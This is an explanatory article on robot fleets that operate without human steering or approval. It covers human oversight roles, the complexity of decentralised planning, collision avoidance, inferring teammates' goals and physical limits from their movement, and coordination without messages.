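# Robot fleets without human oversight: how robots infer each other's actions, keep themselves running, and fail

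## What it means for a fleet to run without a person

In May 2026 two humanoid robots made a bed together without exchanging any messages, according to *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, an account by their Californian maker, Figure AI. The same month Figure ran humanoids on a package-sorting line, but it networked these robots to keep the conveyor busy, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). When one robot's battery ran low, another took its place automatically, heise online reported in *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*.

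A robot fleet is a group of robots that one operator runs as a unit, in a warehouse, on a factory floor or across a city. People often call such a fleet autonomous, but the word conflates two properties. One is whether anybody steers the robots, approves what they do or stands by to help. The other is whether the robots send each other data. In the Figure demonstrations, nobody controlled either team, according to Figure, but only the bed-makers also worked without messages. Conversely, a dozen pilots can fly a dozen drones that exchange no data. The evidence that no people were involved in the demonstrations is mostly Figure's word. Some viewers of the package stream suspected hidden remote operators, a theory that TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* finds unconvincing.

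### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several separate traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm, and in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's responses also serve as training data.

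The strictest wording comes from the debate over weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that reserved "human-in-the-loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The same scale can be applied to robot fleets. With a human in the loop, a robot waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while someone watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises its actions.

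A system can count as human-out-of-the-loop on this scale and still depend on people. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) defines that mode as one with no human intervention, supervision or approval from start to finish. Its example is a Microsoft system that predicts equipment faults and dispatches technicians. The definition covers only detection and dispatch, so it leaves out the technicians, who are still needed to repair the equipment. Claims about robot fleets leave people out in the same way, so it helps to ask about four human roles separately.

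**Steering** means commanding a robot's movements, usually from a distance (teleoperation). Fleet operators want to remove this role first. *HECTOR* (2026), a study of how people supervise robot fleets, notes that teleoperation scales poorly because the operator's workload and the delay both grow with fleet size.

**Approving** means saying yes or no to an action the robot has already worked out. It takes less effort per decision than steering and fails differently. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents, who stop looking closely at what they approve after enough requests. They also lose track of the situation, so they are badly placed to take over when something goes wrong. The evidence comes largely from software and from older research on automation, but a warehouse supervisor who clicks through hundreds of robot requests would face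 the same pressures and contribute little, despite formally approving each action.

**Rescuing** means helping a robot that is stuck. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) lists this among the jobs that coming humanoid robots will create. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. These staff give advice and do not drive. Only a separate team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

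Advising a vehicle can overlap with steering it. In 2026, Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators of autonomous vehicles in the United States, and all of them claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. The senator's report argues that federal crash investigators' findings about an incident with a Waymo vehicle cast doubt on this claim. If a vehicle will act on bad advice, the adviser has some of a driver's power but can't see the road as a driver would.

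**Maintaining** covers repairs, spare parts, cleaning and software updates. Public claims about autonomy rarely mention it. For example, Fox News relayed Figure's statement that its robots had sorted packages for more than 24 hours "without human control". This means that nobody steered the robots, but a fleet could fit that description even with a repair crew waiting in the next room.

A fleet can drop some of these roles and keep others. Waymo has removed routine human steering but kept human rescue. A rescuer on call fits badly on the in-on-out scale, because that person goes hours without approving or watching anything. The fleet may still depend on being able to reach them.

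### Where the decisions sit

When no person directs the robots, software has to divide the work. The basic unit of that software is a policy, the rule or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In many recent humanoids, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands for one robot. Fleet designs differ in what information each robot's policy receives and in what sets its goal.

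Under central control, one program gathers information from all the robots and sends them instructions. KinetIQ, which the London company Humanoid announced in February 2026, works this way at the fleet level. According to Humanoid's *Introducing KinetIQ*, the top layer takes in task requests and site information, assigns jobs to wheeled and two-legged robots, and arranges for one robot to replace another at a workstation. The Robot Report's *KinetIQ framework from Humanoid orchestrates robot fleets* (2026) adds that this layer reports problems and completed work to the site's management software.

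The fleet program assigns robots to workstations, and each robot controls its own movements. A language model for each robot breaks that robot's assignment into steps. Then, 5 to 10 times a second, a vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a short sequence of target poses for the hands, torso or pelvis. Another controller, running 50 times a second, keeps the robot balanced while it reaches them.

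KinetIQ also relies on people to help robots that get stuck. Each robot's reasoning layer checks whether the VLA is making progress and, if it is not, requests human help through the fleet layer. A person can then type a new prompt or take over the joints directly. With this design, a robot that lost its link to the fleet layer could not receive new jobs or call for help.

*When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (Yan, Jia and Yang, 2026) describes auction methods in which robots bid for tasks, claim them and agree on who does what without a supervisor. Suppose each robot bids its travelling distance, and the lowest bid wins. Robot A is 3 metres from shelf 1 and 10 from shelf 2; robot B is 5 metres from shelf 1 and 6 from shelf 2. A wins shelf 1, and B, outbid for shelf 1, takes shelf 2. In a consensus-based bundle auction, each robot keeps a list of the best bids it has heard of. The robots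 compare lists with their neighbours and give up any task on which another robot has outbid them, until the lists agree.

No machine is in charge of an auction, but the auction depends heavily on messages. If B's radio drops A's bid, both robots may set off for the same shelf. The auction also decides only who does what, and Yan and colleagues point out that the resulting record of commitments preserves little of what the team has seen or learned.

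Both shelf robots choose their own actions from what they sense and the messages they receive. This is decentralised execution with messages. In implicit coordination, robots send no messages and rely on observing each other and the scene. Swarm robotics has long used simple versions of this, in which robots follow local rules about their nearest neighbours, and many such reactions can produce useful group behaviour. The bed-making pair is a much more elaborate case.

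"Decentralised" describes how a team of robots runs, and a decentralised team may still have been trained centrally. In the most common approach, which Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, all the robots train together with access to information that none of them will have later, such as the true state of the world or the other robots' policies. At run time, each robot has only its own observations.

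### The problem in symbols

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of n robots;
- a set S of states, where a state s is a complete description of the situation, including whatever the robots cannot see;
- for each robot i, a set of actions Aᵢ; the actions that all the robots take at one step form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
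- a transition function Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- for each robot i, a set of observations Oᵢ, together with the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the new state;
- one reward R(s, a), which the whole team shares;
- a horizon H, the number of steps the task lasts.

Each robot has a local policy πᵢ that maps its own history of observations to an action. A solution is a set of policies (π₁, …, πₙ), one per robot, that maximizes the expected total reward. In the bed-making task, the state would include the position of both robots and every fold of the comforter, each robot would observe its own camera images, and the reward could measure how flat the comforter lies. Because the robots share the reward, neither gains by working against the other, and the difficulty comes entirely from each robot's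 incomplete information.

A single robot with a partial view can compress everything it has seen into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and act on that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that such summaries are not generally available once there are several robots. The best way for one robot to pull the comforter depends on what its partner is about to do, which in turn depends on observations the first robot doesn't have. An exact solver therefore has to choose complete rules for both robots together, covering every history that either might encounter.

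The number of candidates grows very quickly. If every robot has k actions and m possible observations, Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the number of joint policies as on the order of

k^( n × (m^H − 1) / (m − 1) ).

The fraction counts the situations in which one robot needs an answer ready: one at the start, m after the first observation, m² after the second, and so on. With only two actions and two observations per robot, the formula gives:

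| Steps (H) | One robot | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10^18 | about 9.9 × 10^27 |

At ten steps, the count for two robots has 616 digits. Figure says its two-minute bedroom task involves thousands of consecutive decisions, made from camera images that can take far more than two values.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even for two robots. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can therefore avoid enough of the search to solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take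 doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential. The one-robot version with a partial view is in the class PSPACE, and the known exact methods for it take only exponential time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two robots. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can cover a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the robot version, each robot is shown a randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the two squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if they are the same square and the tiles differ. Two policies that never lose a point amount to a correct tiling of the entire grid, so finding them is as hard as solving the puzzle. The difficulty lies in fixing two policies in advance that are compatible for every pair of squares, rather than in any single choice a robot makes.

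The theorem is about exact solutions in the worst case, and real fleets use approximations. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that even the exact problem drops to NP-complete, still hard but far below NEXP, when the robots' observations together reveal the full state and no robot's actions affect another's state or observations. Robots handling packages at well-separated stations might come close to meeting these conditions. Two robots holding the same comforter violate the second, since every pull by one changes the cloth in the other's hands.

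Karabulut and Braun instead take advantage of robots being interchangeable. If it makes no difference which robot follows which policy, a planner needs to track only how many follow each. For 12 robots with 8 policies to choose from, this reduces about 69 billion combinations to 50,388. The method limits the growth that comes from adding robots, but not the growth that comes from adding steps. It also requires the robots to be truly alike, so a worn gripper on one would break the symmetry.

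### Why designers give up messages

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the robots could exchange messages instantly, without errors and without using resources. They could then pool everything they saw and act as a single decision-maker. Real links have delays and errors and use resources, so some designers do without messages and accept a harder problem.

Communication takes time away from the task. In an example from Bernstein and colleagues, two robots pushing a box lose pushing time whenever they communicate. Delay also makes information stale. If a message takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, a VLA that issues new predictions 10 times a second has made two in the meantime, and a description of how a sheet was hanging may already be wrong.

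Links also fail. Ordinary radio interference causes data loss, and an adversary can jam a channel by flooding it with noise. Some teams have no link at all. *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of drones beyond radio range and swarms in remote regions. A team that coordinates only by radio can stop coordinating in these conditions, so even designers who have a good link may want robots that can manage for a while without it.

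Coordination also becomes harder as the team grows. If every robot communicates with every other, 10 robots need 45 links and 60 robots need 1,770. Routing everything through one central controller reduces the number of links, but the controller must then choose among joint actions, which are combinations of one action per robot. Their number grows exponentially with the number of robots, as Amato notes. Three robots with 10 actions each have 1,000 joint actions, and ten such robots have 10 billion. A policy that uses only its own robot's observations does not have to choose among joint actions at run time.

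When robots don't exchange messages, they can't correct each other's mistaken beliefs about the team. In the usual failure, which Mehlman and colleagues describe, robots that see different things at different moments form different beliefs about the world, the differences grow, and coordination breaks down. When a robot can see its teammate, the most direct substitute for messages is to watch how the teammate moves.

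## Reading a teammate's goals and limits from its movement

The simplest prediction a robot can make about a teammate is that it will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. If the teammate is at position p with velocity v, the robot expects it to be at p + vt after t seconds. A teammate moving at 0.5 metres per second should be 1.5 metres further on after three seconds. The robot needs only a couple of recent position measurements to make this prediction, and it doesn't need to know the teammate's goal.

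Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that this constant-velocity method could outperform the best neural networks of the time at predicting where pedestrians would walk. The networks had learned features of the places in their training data, which made their predictions worse elsewhere, and the pedestrians' earlier movements did not matter for the prediction. Newer systems still use the method. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025), a robot helped people carry a stick around an obstacle, and its controller extrapolated the person's velocity 3.75 seconds ahead.

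### Sharing the avoidance

Two robots that each react to the other's extrapolated path can weave back and forth until they meet. Suppose they are approaching each other in an aisle. Each swerves far enough to avoid a collision even if the other doesn't, then sees that the way is clear and returns to its original course, which puts them on a collision course again.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Guy and colleagues set out in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), prevents the weaving by having each robot make half the correction. Robot A first works out which relative velocities (its own minus B's) would bring the two into contact within a chosen time, say four seconds. These velocities form the "velocity obstacle". If the current relative velocity lies inside it, A finds u, the smallest change that would move the relative velocity to the edge.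 A takes responsibility for half of u and assumes that B will take the other half. A may then choose any velocity v that satisfies

(v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0,

where v_A is A's current velocity and n is a unit vector pointing straight out of the velocity obstacle at the nearest point on its edge. The inequality draws a line through the space of possible velocities and allows A everything on one side of it. Every further neighbour adds another line. A picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would have liked, which is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

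For example, take two round robots, each 0.5 metres wide, whose centres are 4 metres apart. They drive towards each other at 1 metre per second each, so their relative speed is 2 metres per second. They touch if their centres come within 0.5 metres. The smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a collision is 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.25 metres per second, almost all of it sideways, and each robot contributes 0.125 metres per second. If they meet exactly head-on, left and right are equally good, so they also need a convention, an arbitrary shared rule such as both passing on the right.

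The robots exchange no messages, but A's calculation is correct only if B follows the same rule. If B drives straight on, A's first correction provides about half the clearance needed. A keeps recalculating and correcting, so it may still get past, but it will turn later and more sharply. A human-driven forklift or a robot from another manufacturer could easily drive straight on like this.

ORCA uses a neighbour's position, size and velocity to keep robots apart. For a job like making a bed, a robot also has to infer which corner its partner is heading for, preferably before the partner arrives.

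### From a path to a goal

A planner works out actions from a goal, and an observer can reverse this reasoning to infer which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand each other in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed people animated figures moving through mazes and compared the viewers' guesses about the figures' goals with the model's. The results supported the idea that people make roughly this inference, at least for simple mazes.

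The model assumes that the figure, or the teammate, is noisily rational: it usually takes an efficient route but sometimes takes a worse one, and the worse the route, the less likely it is. Bayes' rule then turns the observed path into a belief about the goal:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × extra cost of the path under G).

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before seeing the teammate move. The extra cost is the distance the teammate has covered so far, plus the shortest remaining distance to G, minus the shortest distance to G from where it started. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the observer counts a detour as evidence against a goal. The observer learns little from the path when β is close to zero, because the teammate might do anything, but when β is large, even a small detour nearly rules a goal out.

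Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from each of two bed corners, which seem equally likely as goals. After travelling 1 metre, it is 1.1 metres from the first corner and 1.8 metres from the second. Its extra path is 1 + 1.1 − 2 = 0.1 metres if it is going to the first corner and 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8 metres if it is going to the second. With β at 3 per metre, the observed path is exp(3 × 0.7) ≈ 8.2 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. The first corner therefore has a probability of 8.2/9.2 ≈ 0.89.

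That figure depends heavily on β. The same path gives the first corner a probability of 0.67 if β is 1 and 0.999 if β is 10. The figure also depends on the starting probabilities. If the robot had gone to the second corner four times out of five on previous days, the observer would start by giving the first corner a probability of 0.2, and with β at 3 the path would raise that only to 0.67.

The calculation also simplifies the probability of a path under a goal, which is strictly the path's weight divided by the total weight of all possible paths to that goal. These totals can differ between goals. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, approximate each total by a constant times the weight of the best path. If the constant is the same for every goal, it cancels, and only the extra cost is left. This assumption is reasonable for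 two corners across an open floor, but less safe if the first corner has one narrow route and the second has a dozen good ones.

An observer does not have to fix β in advance. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep a joint belief over the goal and β, and update it after every movement. For each step, they calculate the probability of an action u in state z as

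π(u | z; β, g) = exp(β Q(z, u; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(z, u′; g)),

where Q measures how good the action is for reaching goal g and the sum runs over all the available actions u′. They then multiply the old belief in each pair (β, g) by the probability that the pair gave to the observed action, and rescale so that the beliefs add up to one.

Suppose a teammate can choose among three moves with values of 0, −1 and −2. It makes the worst move about 0.2% of the time if β = 3 and about 30% of the time if β = 0.1. Seeing that move once therefore raises the odds of β = 0.1 over β = 3 by a factor of roughly 130. The observer then predicts a wider spread of future positions and can leave the teammate more room.

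*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) interprets β as the observer's confidence in its own model, which is more useful here. A low estimate may mean that the model lacks something, such as a puddle that the observed person or robot is avoiding, rather than that the person or robot is behaving irrationally. Without a check like this, an observer with the wrong model can become very sure of the wrong goal.

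A robot has to infer a teammate's goals and limits quickly enough to keep up with the teammate's movement. Lu and colleagues' predictor simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. It produces predictions 125 times a second and runs about 300 times faster than an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They used it to steer a robot among several people. Robots from one fleet might be easier to predict than people, because the observer could use a copy of its own planner to model its teammate.

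A sensible planner can still produce a path that looks foolish. A robot with little time to think may enter a blocked aisle and have to back out, and noise in its individual steps explains this poorly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models a planner that searches a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. The observer simulates such planners with different goals and keeps those whose plans fit what it sees. It can therefore infer the goal even when the other agent backtracks or fails irreversibly.

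### Moving so that teammates can tell

A robot can move in ways that make its goal easier to infer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly. Reaching straight for one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for much of the reach either bottle could be the target. If the target is the right-hand bottle, swinging the reach out to the right is less predictable but more legible.

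Dragan and Srinivasa score the legibility of a path by the probability that an observer gives to the true goal G*, averaged over the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early on; one choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration. For a four-second reach checked at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the probability of the true goal at those times is 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 on a direct path, the path's score, a weighted average, is 0.64. A curved path with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 scores 0.73. Both paths end at the same bottle, but the curved one makes the goal clear about a second earlier.

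The planner begins with the most efficient path and repeatedly bends it in whatever direction raises the score. This produces exaggerated movements, even though nobody programs the planner to exaggerate. To plan this way, the robot needs a higher-order belief, a belief about what its observer believes.

Without a limit, the planner can exaggerate a path too much. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example with two goals, a bigger detour always improves the score. They therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested different limits on people who watched a moving dot. Legibility was highest at an intermediate limit, and looser limits did not improve it. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal and more likely to think the dot was going to neither target.

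Their earlier test used a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human reaching for an object. Legible paths had a real but small advantage. On a scale that rewarded fast, correct guesses, viewers scored 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones. A weakness of the method is that its formula depends on what the observer regards as efficient, and people disagree about that for an unfamiliar machine. Viewers did not find HERB's direct reach more expected than its curved one, and when the researchers asked five people how they thought HERB would move, they got five different answers. Robots in one fleet could avoid this problem by sharing a definition of efficiency.

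Later work replaces hand-written cost functions with learned ones. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes methods that extract the features of legible movement from data. It also describes methods that use diffusion models, which generate motion by gradually refining random noise. These methods can produce paths ranging from ambiguous to unmistakable, so a robot could use a clearer movement only when it needs one.

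In its review of earlier work, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that a planner can keep increasing legibility, or how easily an observer can infer a robot's goal, by accepting a less efficient plan, and that a balance is almost always necessary. A robot working alone gains nothing from a longer path, but a team may recover the lost time if a teammate infers the robot's goal sooner.

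*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested in simulation whether a leader helps its teammate by moving legibly, meaning in a way that makes its goal clear. The pair had to collect six items on a grid in an order only the leader knew, and neither could pick up an item alone. The follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. With a legible leader, the pair finished in significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes and did about equally well on the other two. The follower identified each item 8 to 17 steps earlier on the larger grids, but only half a step to a step earlier on the smaller ones, where the leader had less room to make its movements distinctive.

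The benefit shrank in a second task, where two hunters chased seven prey that could run away. On a 10 × 10 grid, pairs with a legible leader needed about 90 steps to catch them all, compared with 113 for pairs whose leader took the most efficient route. The two larger grids showed no difference. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader gives the prey time to cluster while it signals its intentions. They propose that the leader switch to efficient movement when the prey start to cluster.

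A physical experiment by Yang and Mavrogiannis also provides evidence, though the robot's partner was a person. The two carried a stick and had to go around an obstacle on the same side, with neither in charge. The robot inferred the likely side from the stick's position and both partners' velocities. It measured its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which is one bit when left and right are equally likely and about half a bit when one side has a probability of 0.89. The controller chose movements both to reduce this entropy and to bring the stick closer to its destination.

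Twenty-four people tried each controller three times. They succeeded in 71 of 72 trials (98.6%) with the communicative controller and 64 of 72 (88.9%) with an otherwise identical one that ignored entropy. The communicative robot committed to a side earlier and took a wider path. Without the entropy term, the robot often drove straight at the goal and tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from its partner. Average times were almost the same, at 28.5 and 28.9 seconds, but only because the less communicative robot tended to slow almost to a stop near the obstacle. The task would be harder for a faster pair relying on onboard cameras, because this robot's top speed of 0.3 metres per second gave people plenty of time to adjust, and an overhead motion-capture system tracked both partners.

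Movement is also a weaker signal than an explicit message, at least for human observers. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Without any signal, people answered correctly about 14% of the time, roughly the same as guessing among the six options. Leaning, crouching and similar body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. The researchers had not optimised the movements to be easy to interpret, so better ones might close some of the gap. A robot could also measure a lean more precisely than a person watching a video, but it would still need to know what the lean meant.

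### Inferring what a teammate cannot do

A robot that knows its teammate's goal can still make a plan the teammate is physically unable to carry out, such as lifting its end of a beam higher than a worn shoulder joint allows. In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn such limits by watching (*Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, 2026). A helper robot watches two others carry an object together. One of them has a hidden physical limit. The helper then replaces the healthy robot and has to carry an object past obstacles with the limited one, a task it has never seen that robot attempt.

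The helper can be misled if it watches only the limited robot. If that robot never bends its elbow past a certain angle, the joint may be faulty, or the task may not have needed more. Its partner may also have compensated for the limit, so that the beam followed a normal path, but this shows in the partner's own movements. The helper therefore judges each possible limit by how well it explains what both robots did.

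The scoring starts from a list of candidate limits. For each candidate c, a behavioural model predicts how the pair would act. Both robots are noisily rational, and each takes account of what the other is likely to do. To compute the prediction, the model starts with both robots choosing at random from the actions they can perform. It adjusts the healthy robot's choices to suit the limited one's, adjusts the limited robot's choices in turn, and repeats. The score for c over the demonstrations D is

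S(c, D) = log Σ_τ p(τ) exp[ Σ log ρ(a₁, a₂ | s, c, τ) ].

The inner sum runs over every step of every demonstration. At each step, ρ is the probability that the model gives to the observed pair of actions, a₁ by the healthy robot and a₂ by the limited one, in state s. The pair of "temperatures" τ sets how random each robot's choices are, so a high temperature corresponds to a low β. The helper doesn't know the temperatures, so the formula averages over a set of possibilities, weighted by p(τ). The belief in each candidate is then proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its score:

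b(c | D) ∝ p(c) exp S(c, D).

An invented example shows why it helps to consider both robots' actions. Suppose the limited robot holds its elbow still while its partner tilts the beam to compensate. If the elbow were healthy, the model would give these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.02 together. If it were faulty, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.30 together. The limited robot's action alone is therefore 3 times as probable with a faulty elbow as with a healthy one, while the two actions together are 15 times as probable. After a second identical step, these ratios would be 9 and 225.

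Ye and colleagues tried this in three simulated settings:

| Setting | Possible limits on one robot | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents pushing the ends of a rod on a flat surface | It can push only within a certain range of directions | 2,665 |
| Two fixed industrial arms (UR5) holding a beam | One or two joints have a reduced speed or range | 172 |
| Two UR5 arms on mobile bases holding a beam | The arm has a limit, the base can drive only in some directions, or both | 475 |

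Solving the behavioural model for every candidate at every step would take too long in the larger settings, so the researchers trained neural networks on simulated pairs with known limits. For the rod, the network predicts how valuable each action is, and the helper computes the score from those predictions. For the arms, networks estimate the score directly. A separate check discards any candidate that could not physically have produced the observed movement.

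The error is the fraction of entries the helper gets wrong in a yes-or-no description of the limits. In the mobile setting, where arm and base count equally, the error when the helper watched both robots fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.130 after two, 0.069 after four and 0.009 after eight. When the helper used only the limited robot's actions, the error after eight demonstrations was 0.042. With fixed arms, watching both robots roughly halved the error regardless of the number of demonstrations. With the rod, watching both helped a great deal at first, but after four demonstrations the limited robot's behaviour alone was enough.

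Low error figures can be misleading in the fixed-arm setting because nearly all of the description's 18 entries are "no limit". On the three test cases, an observer that always reported a fully healthy arm would have an error of only 0.074. An earlier inference method, CE-CM-Div, had exactly that error at every number of demonstrations. Ye and colleagues' method reached 0.019, which is about one wrong entry in every three cases.

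What matters more is whether the knowledge helps the two robots work together. At each step, the helper's planner tries out several sequences of its own actions and predicts the partner's responses, allowing only actions that the inferred limits permit. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. With obstacles in the way, the pairs succeeded this often:

| What the planner knows about the partner's limits | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
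|---|---|---|---|
| The true limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Limits inferred from eight demonstrations | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Limits inferred by CE-CM-Div | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Nothing from the demonstrations | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |

Each figure comes from 27 trials, so inferring the limits led to one more failure with the rod, one more with the fixed arms and two more with the mobile arms than knowing the true limits did. These differences are too small to mean much, but the gap between inferring the limits and ignoring them is large in all three settings. A policy that imitated the healthy robot's actions failed every time there were obstacles, because the demonstrations had none.

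The mobile arms failed in almost 30% of trials even when the planner was given the true limits, so some of the difficulty lies in planning. The planner compared only four action sequences at each step for the arms, compared with 64 in each of three rounds for the rod. More computing might help the arms as much as better inference would.

The test favoured the method in several ways. The helper knew the goal of every demonstration and how the objects would respond to each action. It saw the complete state of the scene and both robots' actions, and it chose from a finite list of possible limits. It also knew the behavioural model that the researchers had used to generate the demonstrations. Real robots' policies may not fit any such model, and a helper could then mistake an unusual policy for a faulty joint. The limits also stayed fixed throughout, whereas a failing motor can get worse during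 a shift.

Ye and colleagues made these assumptions to isolate the inference problem, and they say the next step is to relax them. Full observation may be the hardest to replace outside a simulator. The helper would have to estimate its teammates' joint movements from its own cameras, and the beam, a shelf or another robot would sometimes block the view.

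## Coordinating with teammates that are out of sight

A shelf, a wall or distance can hide a teammate for minutes. A robot that cannot exchange messages then has to simulate the teammate. It starts from the last position it saw, applies a model of how the teammate moves and decides, and plans around the result. The simulation becomes less reliable with time. If a teammate drives at 1.05 metres per second and the model uses 1, the prediction is off by 3 metres after a minute, and one unexpected turn can add a much larger error.

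Ito and Kamimura (2026), in *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering*, tested a simple form of this in simulation. The robots had to divide themselves among several places that each needed a set number of robots, and they could see only about 5 metres. Each robot kept a list of the teammates it had seen, with an estimated position and a probability that the teammate was real and not a false detection. It used new measurements to correct the entries for teammates in view. For a teammate out of range, it moved the estimated position forward at the teammate's last estimated velocity and left the probability almost unchanged. Each robot then ran an auction by itself, calculating a bid for everyone on its list.

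The robots' lists differ because they have seen different teammates at different moments, so their private auctions can have different results. Two robots may each conclude that the other will take the last place, and leave it empty. Ito and Kamimura's robots repeated the auction as they moved and saw more, which gradually removed many of these conflicts. With many false detections, 10 robots filled three places correctly in 96.5% of trials, and 15 robots filled four places in 78.0%. With a simpler tracker, which matched each measurement to the nearest teammate on the list, the rates were 61.5% and 10.5%. A robot that chose the wrong place in these trials had up to three minutes to go elsewhere, whereas two robots lifting a beam might not get a second attempt.

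### When beliefs diverge

Robots with different beliefs can still act together, as long as they all choose the same joint action. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (2024) calls this *action consistency*. Suppose one robot expects plan X to take 40 seconds and plan Y to take 60, while its teammate expects 55 and 58. Both choose X because each expects it to be faster.

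The plan they agree on may still be a poor one. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives the example of two robots looking for fires. Each has observed that its own area almost certainly has no fire, but has not shared this. Each is therefore most uncertain about the area its teammate occupies, so both choose the plan of swapping places. If they had shared their observations, they would have checked a third area instead.

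To avoid this, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman have each robot consider everything its teammate might have observed. The robot works out the best joint plan for each possibility and selects the plan most likely to be best. It then repeats the calculation from the teammate's side to check that the teammate would select the same plan. If the robot is not confident enough, it communicates. The method therefore needs a fallback communication link, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of unshared observations. If each robot has ten unshared yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible histories on each side and more than a million combinations.

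### Reasoning about what teammates believe

Robots with no link at all can try to keep their teammates' simulations accurate. To do this, they need higher-order beliefs. Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo (2025), in *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems*, count the orders from the robot's own point of view. For a robot called blue, with teammates red and green, they are:

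| Order | What blue has a belief about | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| First | Where red is and what it is doing | Searching somewhere else |
| Second | Where red believes blue is | Returning to that position after a detour |
| Third | Where red believes green is | Predicting what red will decide |

Planning with such beliefs is called epistemic planning: a planner considers what each robot knows and believes, as well as where everything is.

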